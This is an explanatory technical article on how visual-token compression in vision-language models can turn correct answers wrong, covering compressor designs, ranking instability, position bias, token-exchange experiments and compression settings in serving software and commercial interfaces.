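# Testing vision-language models for failures caused by visual-token compression

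## What visual-token compression is and what a full-token test leaves out

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text, usually a question or an instruction, and writes text in reply. Most such models join an image-recognition network to a large language model. The language model works on sequences of vectors, so the system first converts the image into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. One image can produce hundreds or thousands of them. Visual-token compression reduces this number by discarding tokens, merging them or replacing them with a summary, so that the model answers faster and needs less memory. The compressed model usually gives the same answer as the uncompressed one, but sometimes it gives a wrong answer where the uncompressed model gave the right one. Testing only the uncompressed model cannot catch these failures.

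### From image to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of the research on compression, consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. It takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. It computes a vector for each patch; *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the output as 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Each vector also contains information from other parts of the image, because the encoder's layers mix information across patches. The projector, a small two-layer network, then converts each vector into a visual token of the length that the language model uses for words, which is 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter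 version. The language model, Vicuna, processes the 576 visual tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

The question uses fewer tokens than the image. *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 typically receives fewer than 100 text tokens alongside its 576 visual tokens. The gap is wider in newer models. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, produces 2,880 visual tokens for a 672-by-672-pixel image, and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, accepts up to about 16,000 for a video or a set of images.

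### Why the number of tokens matters

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers in which tokens exchange information through self-attention. In each layer every token receives a set of attention weights, which fix how much it draws on each of the other tokens. As Shang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-PruMerge*, explain, a sequence of N tokens needs an N × N matrix of these weights, so that doubling the sequence quadruples the matrix. Attention is only part of the work, however. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the arithmetic operations in one layer as

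4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm

where n is the length of the whole sequence, d the length of each vector and m the width of the layer's feed-forward network, which processes tokens one by one. Only the middle term grows with the square of n.

With a question of 64 text tokens, the sequence has 640 tokens if all 576 visual tokens are kept and 128 if only 64 are. This reduction cuts the first and last terms to a fifth and the middle term, which grows with the square of the sequence length, to a twenty-fifth. At 640 tokens the middle term is only about 8% of the first when d is 4,096, so most of the saving comes from having fewer tokens to process. At the same width, the middle term overtakes the first at 8,192 tokens, a length that video and sets of images do reach.

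Measured time savings are smaller than the cut in tokens suggests. *SparseVLM* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reports that its compressor cut LLaVA's visual tokens by two-thirds, from 576 to 192, but reduced the time by only a little over a third, from 57.8 to 36.5 milliseconds.

### The families of compressor

A compressor is the procedure that reduces the number of visual tokens. Most designs rely on the redundancy in images. For example, twenty patches of blue sky contain little more information than one.

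One family of compressors selects which visual tokens to keep. Some score each token's importance and keep only the highest-scoring ones. The score is often an attention weight from the vision encoder or the language model. CLIP's vision encoder has an extra "class" token that gathers information about the whole image, and the attention from this token to a patch serves as a measure of the patch's importance. In the language model, the compressor can use the attention from the question's words to each visual token. Other selection methods look for a varied set of tokens instead of scoring importance.

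Merging replaces a group of similar tokens with one token, typically their average. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to Token Merging, a method for image-recognition networks, and contrasts merging with pruning, which permanently discards visual information. Many compressors select tokens first, then merge what remains.

The third family uses learned queries. In BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), 32 trained query vectors draw on the 257 vectors from the image encoder and produce 32 summary vectors, whatever the resolution of the image. The language model receives only these summary vectors. The model is trained with this bottleneck, so nobody can switch it off and run the same model on all 257 vectors. By contrast, a developer can usually add selection or merging to a finished model and remove it again. *Compression Tells Intelligence*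 (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two further groups: methods that pool or downsample the image features, and methods that learn a compression policy by reinforcement learning.

Compressors also differ in where they act and whether they use the question, and the two are usually linked. Visual tokens and question tokens are first processed together in the language model, so a compressor that acts earlier, just after the encoder, tends to be what *SparseVILA* (2025) calls query-agnostic. It keeps the same tokens of a photograph whether the user asks about the weather or a licence plate, while a query-aware compressor can keep different tokens for each question. Some early compressors do use the question, such as TRIM, which uses CLIP to match patches with it.

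Six compressors recur in the research:

- FastV, from Chen and colleagues, runs the first layers of the language model on every visual token and then, typically after the second layer, drops those that received the least attention.
- VisionZip, which Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VisionZip*, proposed, keeps the tokens with the most attention in the encoder and averages the others into a few "contextual" tokens.
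- VisPruner also starts from encoder attention, but fills part of its budget with tokens that do not duplicate one another.
- PruMerge keeps the tokens whose attention from the class token is unusually high for that image, about 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 on average, and folds similar tokens into them.
- SparseVLM picks out the words of the question that relate most closely to the image and uses their attention to score the visual tokens, layer after layer.
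- DivPrune, by Alvar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *DivPrune*, has no importance score and keeps the set of tokens whose two most similar members are as different as possible.

| Compressor | Where it acts | Uses the question? | Tokens it does not select |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | Inside the language model, after an early layer | Yes, through attention | Dropped |
| VisionZip | After the encoder | No | Merged into contextual tokens |
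| VisPruner | Before the language model | No | Dropped |
| PruMerge | After the encoder | No | Merged into the kept tokens |
| SparseVLM | Inside the language model, over several layers | Yes, through selected words | Some merged, the rest dropped |
| DivPrune | Normally before the language model | No | Dropped |

Published classifications of compressors sometimes differ from the original papers. Jin and colleagues list VisPruner and DivPrune as acting inside the language model, but the original papers place both before it (DivPrune can also run on an intermediate layer). A compressor's name alone is therefore weak evidence of what a particular system does.

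### Top-K selection, with six tokens

The token budget, K, is the number of visual tokens left after compression. (In the FastV paper the letter K stands for a layer of the language model instead.) Selection by importance score then takes three steps. For visual tokens v₁, …, v_N:

1. Compute an importance score s_j for each token v_j.
2. Find the K tokens with the highest scores.
3. Pass these K tokens on in their original order, and drop the other N − K.

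*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the security of compression, defines the budget K as a share r of the N original tokens, rounded up, so K = ⌈rN⌉. Keeping one-ninth of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens gives K = 64. The paper defines the score s_j as the average attention that v_j receives from a chosen set of text tokens.

Suppose an image of a bus in a street has only six patches, and the user asks which route the bus is on. The scores in this example are invented.

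| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Sky | Shop front | Side of bus | Side of bus | Route number | Road |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With K = 3 the compressor keeps v₂, v₃ and v₄. The language model receives patches showing a shop front and two parts of the bus, but not the patch with the route number. It may well still name a route, since no token marks where something is missing. Raising the budget to K = 4 adds only the road patch, which scores 0.01 higher than the route-number patch, so the compressor keeps the route number only when K reaches 5.

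Other compressors would treat the same six tokens differently. A compressor that kept v₃ and v₄ and averaged the other four would produce a token in which the route number has a weight of one quarter. A method that selects for variety might keep only one of the two near-identical pieces of bus, leaving room for the number. A query-aware score might rank v₅ first if the word "route" draws attention to it.

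The toy case is harsher than reality in one respect, because dropping a real visual token does not always lose what its patch shows. Real visual tokens carry some information about their surroundings, and a compressor inside the language model drops tokens only after the early layers have processed all of them.

### Two functions of the same input

Full-token inference runs the model with all the visual tokens it normally produces. Compressed inference runs the same model, with the same weights, on the same input but with the compressor switched on. In the security study, Zhang and colleagues write the first as f(I, T), where I is the image and T the text, and the second as f(I, T; C), where C specifies the layers at which compression happens, the scoring rule and the share of tokens kept. The later layers process different sequences in the two cases, so the answers can differ, and testing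 the model in one case does not establish with certainty how it will behave in the other.

A full-token test gives some evidence of how a model will perform after compression. Yang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip and 64 visual tokens kept 94% of its full-token performance, averaged over eleven benchmarks. A model that does well with all its tokens will probably do fairly well with a ninth of them on similar tasks. But a tester cannot infer how the compressed model will answer any particular question, or how well it will do on a kind of question that the average hardly represents.

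A model can answer correctly with all its visual tokens and fail on the same question after compression. *How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) reports an example with three questions about the figures in a company's accounts. The full-token model answered all three exactly, but got all three wrong with each of VisionZip, PruMerge, VisPruner and DivPrune. For an unpaid dividend of 80.76, the answer with VisionZip was 0.06. For a total of 4012.46, the answer with VisPruner was 4012.43, an error that a reader without the document would have no reason to suspect. With another compressor, QA-MBG, the model answered all three correctly at the same token budget, so the budget was large enough to keep the necessary evidence. These examples come from one document, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

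The second example involves ordinary photographs. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) includes two failures of its own method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 11.1% of the tokens kept. In one, the full-token model correctly answered "bananas", while the compressed model answered "none". In the other, the compressed model wrongly answered that a tennis player's shorts and shoes were the same colour, although the retained patches covered parts of both.

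A deployed system may also use more than one level of compression. Zhang and colleagues point out that some systems adjust the share of tokens they keep to the current load. The same question about the same image could then get different answers at quiet and busy times.

### Four outcomes, and the failure that matters here

For a test item with a known correct answer, the two runs can combine in four ways.

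| | Compressed inference right | Compressed inference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Full-token inference right** | Both right | Loss |
| **Full-token inference wrong** | Gain | Both wrong |

Compression causes a loss when it turns a right answer wrong, and a gain when it turns a wrong answer right. A full-token test determines each item's row in this table but not its column, which depends on the model's answer under compression.

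Testing both versions and comparing their overall accuracy is better, but it still isn't enough to fill in the table. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) expresses accuracy after compression as the original accuracy minus the losses plus the gains. If the full-token model answers 80 of 100 items correctly and the compressed model answers 78, there could be 2 losses and no gains, or 22 losses and 20 gains. In the second case, more than a quarter of the answers that used to be right are now wrong. Only an item-by-item comparison can distinguish the two cases. The distinction matters because a gain doesn't make up for a loss in practice. A user who gets a wrong figure from an invoice is not helped when another user gets a better caption.

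For an image I, a text T and a compressor setting C, a compression-specific failure occurs when full-token inference f(I, T) is right and compressed inference f(I, T; C) is wrong. On a question with a correct answer, this is the same as a loss. If both runs are wrong, the item does not count, even when the two wrong answers differ, because the model already failed without compression.

Under this definition, a failure is specific to a compressor and a token budget. The bus in the toy case causes a failure at K = 4 but may not at K = 5, so "this model fails on this image" is incomplete without the compressor and the budget. The definition also requires the same model in both runs. Yang and colleagues offer a variant of VisionZip with a briefly retrained projector, and comparing that variant with the original LLaVA-1.5 mixes the effect of compression with the effect of the new weights.

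Any kind of image can be used, provided that the runs with and without compression receive the same one. Zhang and colleagues studied images that an attacker had altered and found failures that appeared under compression and disappeared when they switched it off. *VTC-AUDIT* (2026) also requires the full-token model to remain correct, but it tests changes to the image that no attacker designed.

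## Why removing visual tokens can change a correct answer

A compressor causes a failure when it removes visual tokens that the answer depended on and the language model cannot make up for the loss using the tokens that remain. This can happen easily because each token is either kept or removed, however close its score was to the cut-off. Researchers have tested this explanation by changing which tokens are kept while holding the image and the token budget fixed. A tester can do the same with a single wrong answer to find out whether the compressor's choice of tokens caused it.

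### A small change at the cut-off

In the earlier six-patch photograph of the bus, a budget of K = 4 gives the last place to the road patch (score 0.10) and drops the route number (0.09). Suppose that saving a second copy of the photograph at a slightly different quality moves each of these two scores by 0.006.

| Patch | First copy | Kept? | Second copy | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.100 | Yes | 0.094 | No |
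| Route number | 0.090 | No | 0.096 | Yes |

The compressed model has a token for the route number in the second copy but not for the one in the first, although the copies may look identical to the user.

Full-token inference has no such jump. An attention layer adds up the tokens' vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. If the scores in the example serve as the weights, the route number's weight rises from 0.090 to 0.096 when all six tokens are present. With four tokens, the weights rescale to add up to 1, so the route number's weight goes from zero to 0.096/0.856, or about 0.112, a change nearly 19 times as large. This change would be almost as large if the scores had moved less, as long as they still changed places.

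Two neighbouring scores swap order when they move towards each other by more than the gap between them. The gap in the example is 0.01, but real gaps are usually far smaller because the attention weights on 576 visual tokens add up to at most 1, an average of no more than 0.0017 each. The weights can also be fairly even. *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* (2025) reports that the top fifth of visual tokens received only about 40% of the attention from the text. When the weights are this even, many tokens have nearly the same score as the last one kept.

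A compressor might not always keep the same visual tokens from the same image. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and in fast software that order depends partly on which requests are processed together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this can flip a language model's choice between two next words with almost equal scores. The paper is about words, but the same could happen when a compressor compares nearly equal numbers at its cut-off.

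Most changes in which tokens are kept probably do no harm, because images are redundant. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) compared two selection rules on LLaVA-1.5. One selected tokens by the attention they received from the encoder's class token, and the other selected a varied set of tokens relevant to the question. When each rule kept 64 tokens, the two sets shared only about 20 to 26 of them on four benchmarks, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.26 (the tokens both rules chose divided by the tokens either chose). Yet accuracy differed by no more than about three percentage points.

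The individual answers differed more than the average scores. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their relations in photographs, a version of the researchers' compressor that chose tokens only by diversity scored 58.7%, and one that used only attention scored 56.0%. Only the diversity version was right on 8.1% of all questions, and only the attention version was right on 5.3%, so the choice of rule affected whether the answer was correct on about 13% of questions. Two runs of the attention version with different settings disagreed in this way on only 2.4% of questions, so ordinary variation between runs does not account for the difference.

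When a removed token matters to the answer, later layers cannot recover its visual evidence, as *Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) points out. The model still has the question, and its answer depends more on common language patterns and less on the image.

### Noise disturbs the ranking more than the tokens

In January 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from the ranking. They used POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and added random noise that changed each colour value by at most 16 or 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. They compressed the visual tokens once, at the second layer of the language model, and varied the share kept from 100% down to 10%. On both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, noise reduced accuracy more with compression than without it, and the reduction grew as the share of tokens fell.

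With a fifth of the tokens kept by FastV and the stronger noise, LLaVA's accuracy on POPE fell from 88.4% to 79.1%. With all tokens it fell only from 97.8% to 95.5%. (The accuracies are high partly because the researchers used only questions on which the model's answer changed when they took the image away.)

Compression does not always make a model more sensitive to noise. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the same noise lowered LLaVA's score by 13.4 points with all tokens and by 11.0 with FastV. On POPE, LLaVA lost slightly less to noise with SparseVLM than without compression. Averaged over the compressors, models and benchmarks in the study, the share of clean performance lost to random noise was only 2.36 percentage points higher with compression. The POPE curves are good evidence that compression can make a model more sensitive to noise, but they are a weak guide to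 the size of the effect in a given system.

Noise could do its damage in two ways. It could disturb the ranking, so that the compressor keeps the wrong tokens, or it could spoil the content of the tokens that the compressor keeps. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared three runs:

- The clean image, with the tokens that the compressor chose on the clean image.
- The noisy image, with the tokens that the compressor chose on the noisy image.
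- The noisy image, with the token positions that the compressor had chosen on the clean image.

In the third run, the language model received noisy tokens from the patches that would have been kept without the noise. Accuracy recovered most of the way to the clean level, and did so again with noise of up to 64 steps. If noise had mainly damaged the tokens' content, accuracy should have been about as low as in the second run. The noisy tokens were still usable, and most of the loss came from choosing the wrong ones.

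The experiment shows where most of the loss arose on average, but only for one kind of question. POPE asks about whole objects, which usually cover several patches and may survive noise better than small print would. The clean ranking is useful only for diagnosis, because a deployed system that receives a noisy image has no clean copy to compute it from.

The full-token model copes with the same disturbance because its later layers can correct it. Zhang and colleagues followed the rankings through the layers, using images they had adversarially altered to disturb the ranking at the second layer. With all tokens present, later layers turned their attention back to the relevant patches. With compression at the second layer, those patches were no longer there. In a system that compresses at several layers, an early mistake carries through to all the later ones.

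### Measuring how stable a ranking is

The same study measured the disturbance by ranking the tokens of the clean image and of the noisy image and comparing the two rankings in four ways. Two of the measures describe the whole ranking. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of tokens and counts the pairs that stay in the same order (C) and those that change order (D). For N tokens without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

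Spearman's ρ uses the distance d that each token moves in the ranking:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The other two measures cover the ends of the ranking. Top-100 preservation is the share of the 100 highest-ranked tokens that remain in the top 100 after the noise. Bottom-100 infiltration is the share of the 100 lowest-ranked tokens that move into the top 100. As Zhang and colleagues increased the noise, both correlations and the preservation rate fell, while the infiltration rate rose.

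For a tester, the share of kept tokens that stays the same at the budget in use is more informative than τ or ρ. Between the two copies of the bus image, one pair of tokens out of 15 changes order, so τ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Two tokens each move by one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Both values suggest a stable ranking, and at K = 3 the model keeps the same tokens in both copies. But at K = 4 it loses or gains the only patch that contains the answer. Three of the four kept tokens stay the same at that budget, though this share doesn't show whether the token that changed was the important one.

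Song and colleagues also found instability under milder changes. They reduced and restored the resolution of images, tinted them slightly blue, blurred them or added light noise. These changes hardly affected the full-token model. Its accuracy on GQA stayed between 62.0% and 62.3%, against 61.9% on the originals, and between 94.4% and 95.7% of its answers stayed right or stayed wrong. The attention scores changed more. To measure how unstable each token's score was, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the score across the altered copies by its mean.

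They then removed groups of tokens that had similar average attention scores but differed in how stable those scores were across copies of an image. Removing the stable tokens hurt accuracy more than removing the unstable ones. A high score that persists across copies is therefore better evidence that a token is useful than an equally high score in only one copy.

Attention scores still identify useful patches on the whole. In a further test by Song and colleagues, between 70% and 91% of the top-ranked tokens stayed at the top after the image changed, with the lowest figure at the tightest setting, 64 tokens. When they removed the most-attended tokens until only 64 remained, accuracy on GQA fell to 38.7%, compared with 55.2% when they removed the same number at random. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that accuracy collapsed when they kept the lowest-ranked tokens. The problem is the minority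 of tokens whose ranking changes, and a tighter budget leaves fewer other tokens to make up for their loss.

### Exchanging tokens with the budget fixed

The clean-ranking experiment changes many tokens at once. *Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment that exchanges only a few. The experiment used LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip. At a total budget of K = 32, for example, VisionZip keeps 27 tokens directly and adds 5 contextual ones.

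The questions came from POPE, TextVQA and MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly on the clean image, both with all tokens and at each of four token budgets (192, 128, 64 and 32). They then altered the images in small adversarial steps and, for each budget, stopped at the first check where the model was still right with all tokens but wrong with the compressed set. After that, they kept the image and its encoded tokens fixed.

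For each of these failures, they swapped a small share of the directly kept tokens for the same number of tokens that VisionZip had left out, then rebuilt the contextual tokens and ran the language model again. A 7.5% exchange means 2 tokens at K = 32 and 12 at K = 192. The budget did not change, so any change in the answer had to come from which tokens were in the set.

To decide which tokens to exchange, the researchers estimated how strongly each one supported the correct answer. They multiplied the token's vector by a factor g, set to 1, and calculated how a slight increase in g would affect the model's error on the correct answer:

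support = −∂L/∂g, at g = 1

Here L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A token has high support if strengthening it would make the correct answer more likely. The guided exchange added the omitted tokens with the highest support and removed the kept tokens with the lowest. For comparison, the researchers ran 40 series of random exchanges for each failure.

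At 7.5%, the guided exchange repaired 42.0% of the failures, and the random exchange repaired 17.4%. Two further runs guided only one side of the exchange.

| Share of failures repaired | Random tokens taken out | Low-support tokens taken out |
|---|---|---|
| **Random tokens brought in** | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| **High-support tokens brought in** | 33.4% | 42.0% |

Adding useful tokens raised the repair rate by 15.0 percentage points, averaged over the two ways of removing tokens. Choosing the right tokens to remove raised it by 9.6 points on average. Doing both raised it by only 2 points less than the sum of the gains from doing each alone.

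Whether restoring evidence or careful removal helped more depended on the token budget. At K = 32, restoring evidence added 18.6 points and careful removal only 3.8. At K = 192, they added 12.6 and 15.9 points. So missing evidence was the main problem at the tight budget, while at the loose one the tokens that remained mattered at least as much. Careful removal may help because the low-support tokens pushed the model towards the wrong answer, or because it spared useful tokens that random removal would have removed. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

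Replacing a few tokens at random repaired about one failure in six, which suggests that small changes could make many of these answers right or wrong. A tester therefore cannot conclude that a particular missing patch caused a failure merely because the answer became correct after a swap.

Even when Li and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any exchange of up to 15% of the tokens corrected it, guided exchanges repaired only 53.4% of failures and random exchanges 31.0%. Some of the remaining failures may have needed more tokens than the exchange allowed, and in others the alteration may have damaged the tokens themselves.

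The researchers examined this last possibility by measuring representation drift, which is how far a token's vector in the altered image has turned away from its vector in the clean image:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Drift is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are opposite. The researchers divided the failures into three groups by the average drift of the tokens that the guided exchange had restored.

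| Drift of the restored tokens | Mean drift | Gain from restoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.314 | 20.5 points |
| Middle third | 0.395 | 14.0 points |
| Highest third | 0.452 | 10.3 points |

Restored tokens helped less when they had changed more, with the gain falling by about 8.1 points for each additional 0.1 of drift. This fits the idea that an exchange repairs an answer by returning evidence that is still readable. But this is a correlation, and it is weaker evidence than the result of the exchange itself. The researchers did not vary drift independently, and images with high drift may have been harder in other ways. The pattern was also uneven across budgets. At K = 64, the gain was 18.2 points in the lowest-drift third, 7.0 in the middle third and 18.0 in the highest.

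The experiment shows that the choice of tokens can cause a failure, but several limits affect how far its percentages generalize. The guide used the correct answer, which a deployed system does not know in advance, so such a system could not reach the 42.0% repair rate. The failures were a selected set from one model with one compressor, all on adversarial images, and the selection excluded every question that compression had already caused the model to get wrong on the clean image. The percentages may be quite different for ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues also note that their exchanges do not isolate other effects of removing tokens, such as disruption of the image's spatial layout, which matters for locating objects.

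### Scores that follow position instead of content

Noise and close scores make a selection unpredictable, but attention scores also have consistent biases. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that text-to-image attention in LLaVA-1.5 favours patches near the bottom of the image and patches in the padding, regardless of their content. Padding is the blank strips added to make a non-square photograph square.

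The bias toward the bottom of the image arises because language models tend to give more attention to recent tokens. The model processes the patches row by row, so the bottom row comes last, closest to the question. The bias toward padding resembles a known effect in language models called an attention sink, in which a token without meaning, such as the marker at the start of a text, receives a large share of the attention.

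Selection then strengthens the preference for late tokens. Zhao and colleagues fitted curves of the form μe^(σx) to the average attention at each position and to how often each position survived compression, where x runs from 0 at the first visual token to 1 at the last. For FastV on VQAv2, a benchmark of general questions about photographs, σ was 0.91 for attention and 2.56 for survival. On the fitted curves, the last token received about 2.5 times as much attention as the first but was about 13 times as likely to survive. The difference grows because a small advantage in attention is enough to put a token above the cut-off. Most of the compressors and benchmarks they measured showed a similar effect, although SparseVLM showed no increase on a set of science questions.

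In one example, a model using SparseVLM was asked about a ruler. SparseVLM kept patches of padding near the bottom of the image but dropped the ones showing the digits 2, 3 and 4, and the model answered incorrectly. After the researchers corrected the scores, SparseVLM kept the digits and the model answered correctly.

The correction divides each score by the value of the fitted curve at that position and sets the score of all padding to zero. Zhao and colleagues tested each step alone, with 128 tokens kept, and averaged the results over VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA.

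| Correction | FastV | PyramidDrop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Position only | 64.0 | 63.6 |
| Padding only | 64.2 | 63.8 |
| Both | 64.6 | 64.0 |

PyramidDrop scores tokens much as FastV does but removes them in several stages. The gains from the two corrections overlap, probably because a wide photograph has some of its padding at the bottom, where the two biases coincide. Together, the corrections raised FastV's average over ten benchmarks from 59.6 to 62.5, compared with 63.1 for the full-token model. Biased scores therefore caused most of FastV's loss at this token budget, and the budget was large enough to avoid that part of the loss. SparseVLM, which had lost less, rose from 62.0 to 62.4.

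Replacing the padding's usual uniform colour with random colours or a mirror image of the photograph helped little. With these fills, FastV averaged at most 62.3 over the three benchmarks, compared with 64.2 when it could not select padding.

Researchers disagree about both the cause and the shape of the bias. *ASAP* (2026) attributes it to rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding token positions in language models, which lowers the attention between tokens that are far apart. Zhao and colleagues tested this by leaving out the position information when FastV computed its scores. Results improved on some benchmarks, but the average over all ten fell from 59.6 to 58.4, so this fix did not improve FastV overall.

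*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) examined 8,910 POPE samples and found that FastV kept tokens near the end of the sequence far more often than others. The paper suggests that this bias may be why some compressors do worse than random selection, which covers the image evenly. *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs* instead found that FastV favoured both the beginning and the end, so testers can't assume a particular pattern. Averaging the positions of the kept tokens over a few hundred images will show the pattern of the system being tested.

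Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment*, argue that compressors should not use the text at all because it is an unreliable guide to which visual tokens matter. They select tokens using only the attention among visual tokens. Zhao and colleagues object that such a compressor cannot identify which patches the question is about. Both points are reasonable, and they imply different failures. A compressor guided by text attention may lose a relevant patch because it is near the top of the image, while one that ignores the question may lose it because it is small and inconspicuous.

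### Tracing a single failure to the compressor

A tester who can read and set the list of tokens that the compressor keeps can repeat these experiments on a single wrong answer. The first run uses the same image with all its tokens to check whether the failure happens only with compression. The other runs narrow down the cause.

| Run | If the answer becomes right | If it stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
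| Same image, all tokens | The failure is specific to compression | The model fails without compression too |
| Altered image, with the token positions chosen on the clean image | The alteration caused a harmful change in the selection | The alteration may have damaged the tokens themselves |
| Same image and budget, with the relevant patches exchanged in | Missing evidence is the likely cause | The evidence may be damaged, or the model may need more of it |
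| Same image and budget, with padding excluded from the selection | Padding took places that the evidence needed | Padding alone does not explain the failure |

The second run needs a clean image that the compressed model answers correctly. If compression fails on an ordinary photograph from the start, there is no better ranking to borrow, so the tester has to begin with the exchange. The guide can use the answer here because the aim is to explain a failure, not to prevent one. A person can often skip the gradient calculation and point to the patches that show the evidence, such as a route number or the total on an invoice. However, a token also carries information from other patches, so the most useful token may not be exactly where the evidence appears.

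Each exchange needs to be compared with random exchanges of the same size. Suppose restoring the patch with the route number corrects the answer. If only 3 of 40 random exchanges also correct it, the missing patch is a convincing explanation for the error. If 30 do, the answer was so unstable that most changes would have corrected it, and the tester has learned little about that patch. Running the unchanged compressed model several times first will show whether the answer varies on its own.

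How the exchange works depends on the compressor. If the compressor merges tokens, the tester has to rebuild the merged tokens after each exchange, as Li and colleagues did, because an omitted patch may still be part of an average. If it removes tokens at several layers, the tester has to protect a restored patch at every stage, because a later stage can remove it again. A model with learned queries, such as BLIP-2, has no list of kept patches to edit.

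## Recording what is deployed and setting up a matched comparison

A tester can measure how often compression causes failures by running many items through two versions of a system that differ only in the compressor. This requires an exact record of the deployed system. The model's name is not enough, because the same model can run with very different token budgets depending on the software and the launch command.

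### Token reduction in current software and products

vLLM and SGLang are widely used open-source serving packages, which load a model and answer users' requests. Both can remove visual tokens from video. vLLM has an option, off by default, that sets the fraction of each video's tokens to remove. Its method comes from *Efficient Video Sampling* (2025) and drops patches that hardly change from one frame to the next.

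Official instructions for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 VL give three different settings for token pruning. The launch commands from vLLM (2025) set it to 0, while a later vLLM recipe, *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL BF16*, sets it to 75%. SGLang's *Multimodal Language Models* lists a default of 70%. For a newer model, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, NVIDIA (2026) sets pruning to 50% in its general vLLM command but omits the option in its command for the DGX Spark computer.

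The stated percentage can also differ from the share actually removed. vLLM's code scores each token by how much its vector differs from the one at the same place in the previous frame, and it always keeps the whole first frame. For F frames of n tokens each and a pruning rate q, the number kept is

K = max(n, ⌊nF(1 − q)⌋)

With 16 frames of 256 tokens and q = 0.75, the code keeps 1,024 of 4,096 tokens. The first frame keeps all 256 of its tokens, so the other fifteen frames keep only a fifth of theirs. For a four-frame clip at the same q, the code keeps only the first frame's tokens.

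For still images, Intel's OpenVINO toolkit can prune tokens in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. OpenVINO's *Visual Token Pruning (CDPruner)* describes a version of CDPruner, which selects tokens for variety and relevance to the question. By default, OpenVINO splits the tokens into two halves and keeps the same number from each, even if one half shows only sky. The published algorithm does not split the tokens, so published results for CDPruner do not cover this default. OpenVINO reports that the split improves accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL, but warns that it can change which tokens are kept and affect accuracy differently on other inputs.

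Commercial interfaces control the number of visual tokens mainly through image resolution. The limits below come from OpenAI's guide to image inputs, Google's *Media resolution* and Anthropic's *Vision*.

| Model | Setting | Visual tokens or patches per image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | High | Up to 2,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original, also used for "auto" | Up to 30,000; larger images rejected |
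| Gemini 3 and 4 | Low | About 280 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | Default | About 1,120 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | Automatic | Up to 4,784 |
| Earlier Claude models | Automatic | Up to 1,568 |

The names of these settings don't reliably indicate the budget. On GPT-5.4, "auto" works like "high", with at most 2,500 patches, but on GPT-5.5 it works like "original", with at most 10,000. Upgrading from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 can therefore quadruple the limit without a change to the developer's code. On GPT-5.4, "low" can use more tokens than "high". At Cohere, "auto" selects high detail if either side of the image exceeds 768 pixels and low detail otherwise, so a slight crop can change the budget.

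These settings shrink the image before encoding, without using importance scores to choose what to keep. They can still cause a model to misread small print. None of the three companies' guides describes pruning by importance, but the services may do it anyway, because providers don't have to publish their internal processing.

Even the resizing can be hard to establish. In *Preprocessing of hosted `gemma-4-26b-a4b-it`*, a thread on Google's developer forum, legion1 asked how the hosted version of an open Google model prepares images. Someone replied that the server's image processor "isn't exposed or versioned separately" and that the public documentation was the reference. A follow-up question about the default token budget was still unanswered when someone in the thread repeated it.

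Some models vary the number of tokens they use for each part of an image. *InternVL3.5* (2025) describes an open model that divides large images into tiles and represents each tile with 256 tokens. In its Flash version, a small network called a router can reduce this to 64 tokens for tiles that contain little of interest. This halves the number of tokens on average, but the reduction for any one image depends on its content.

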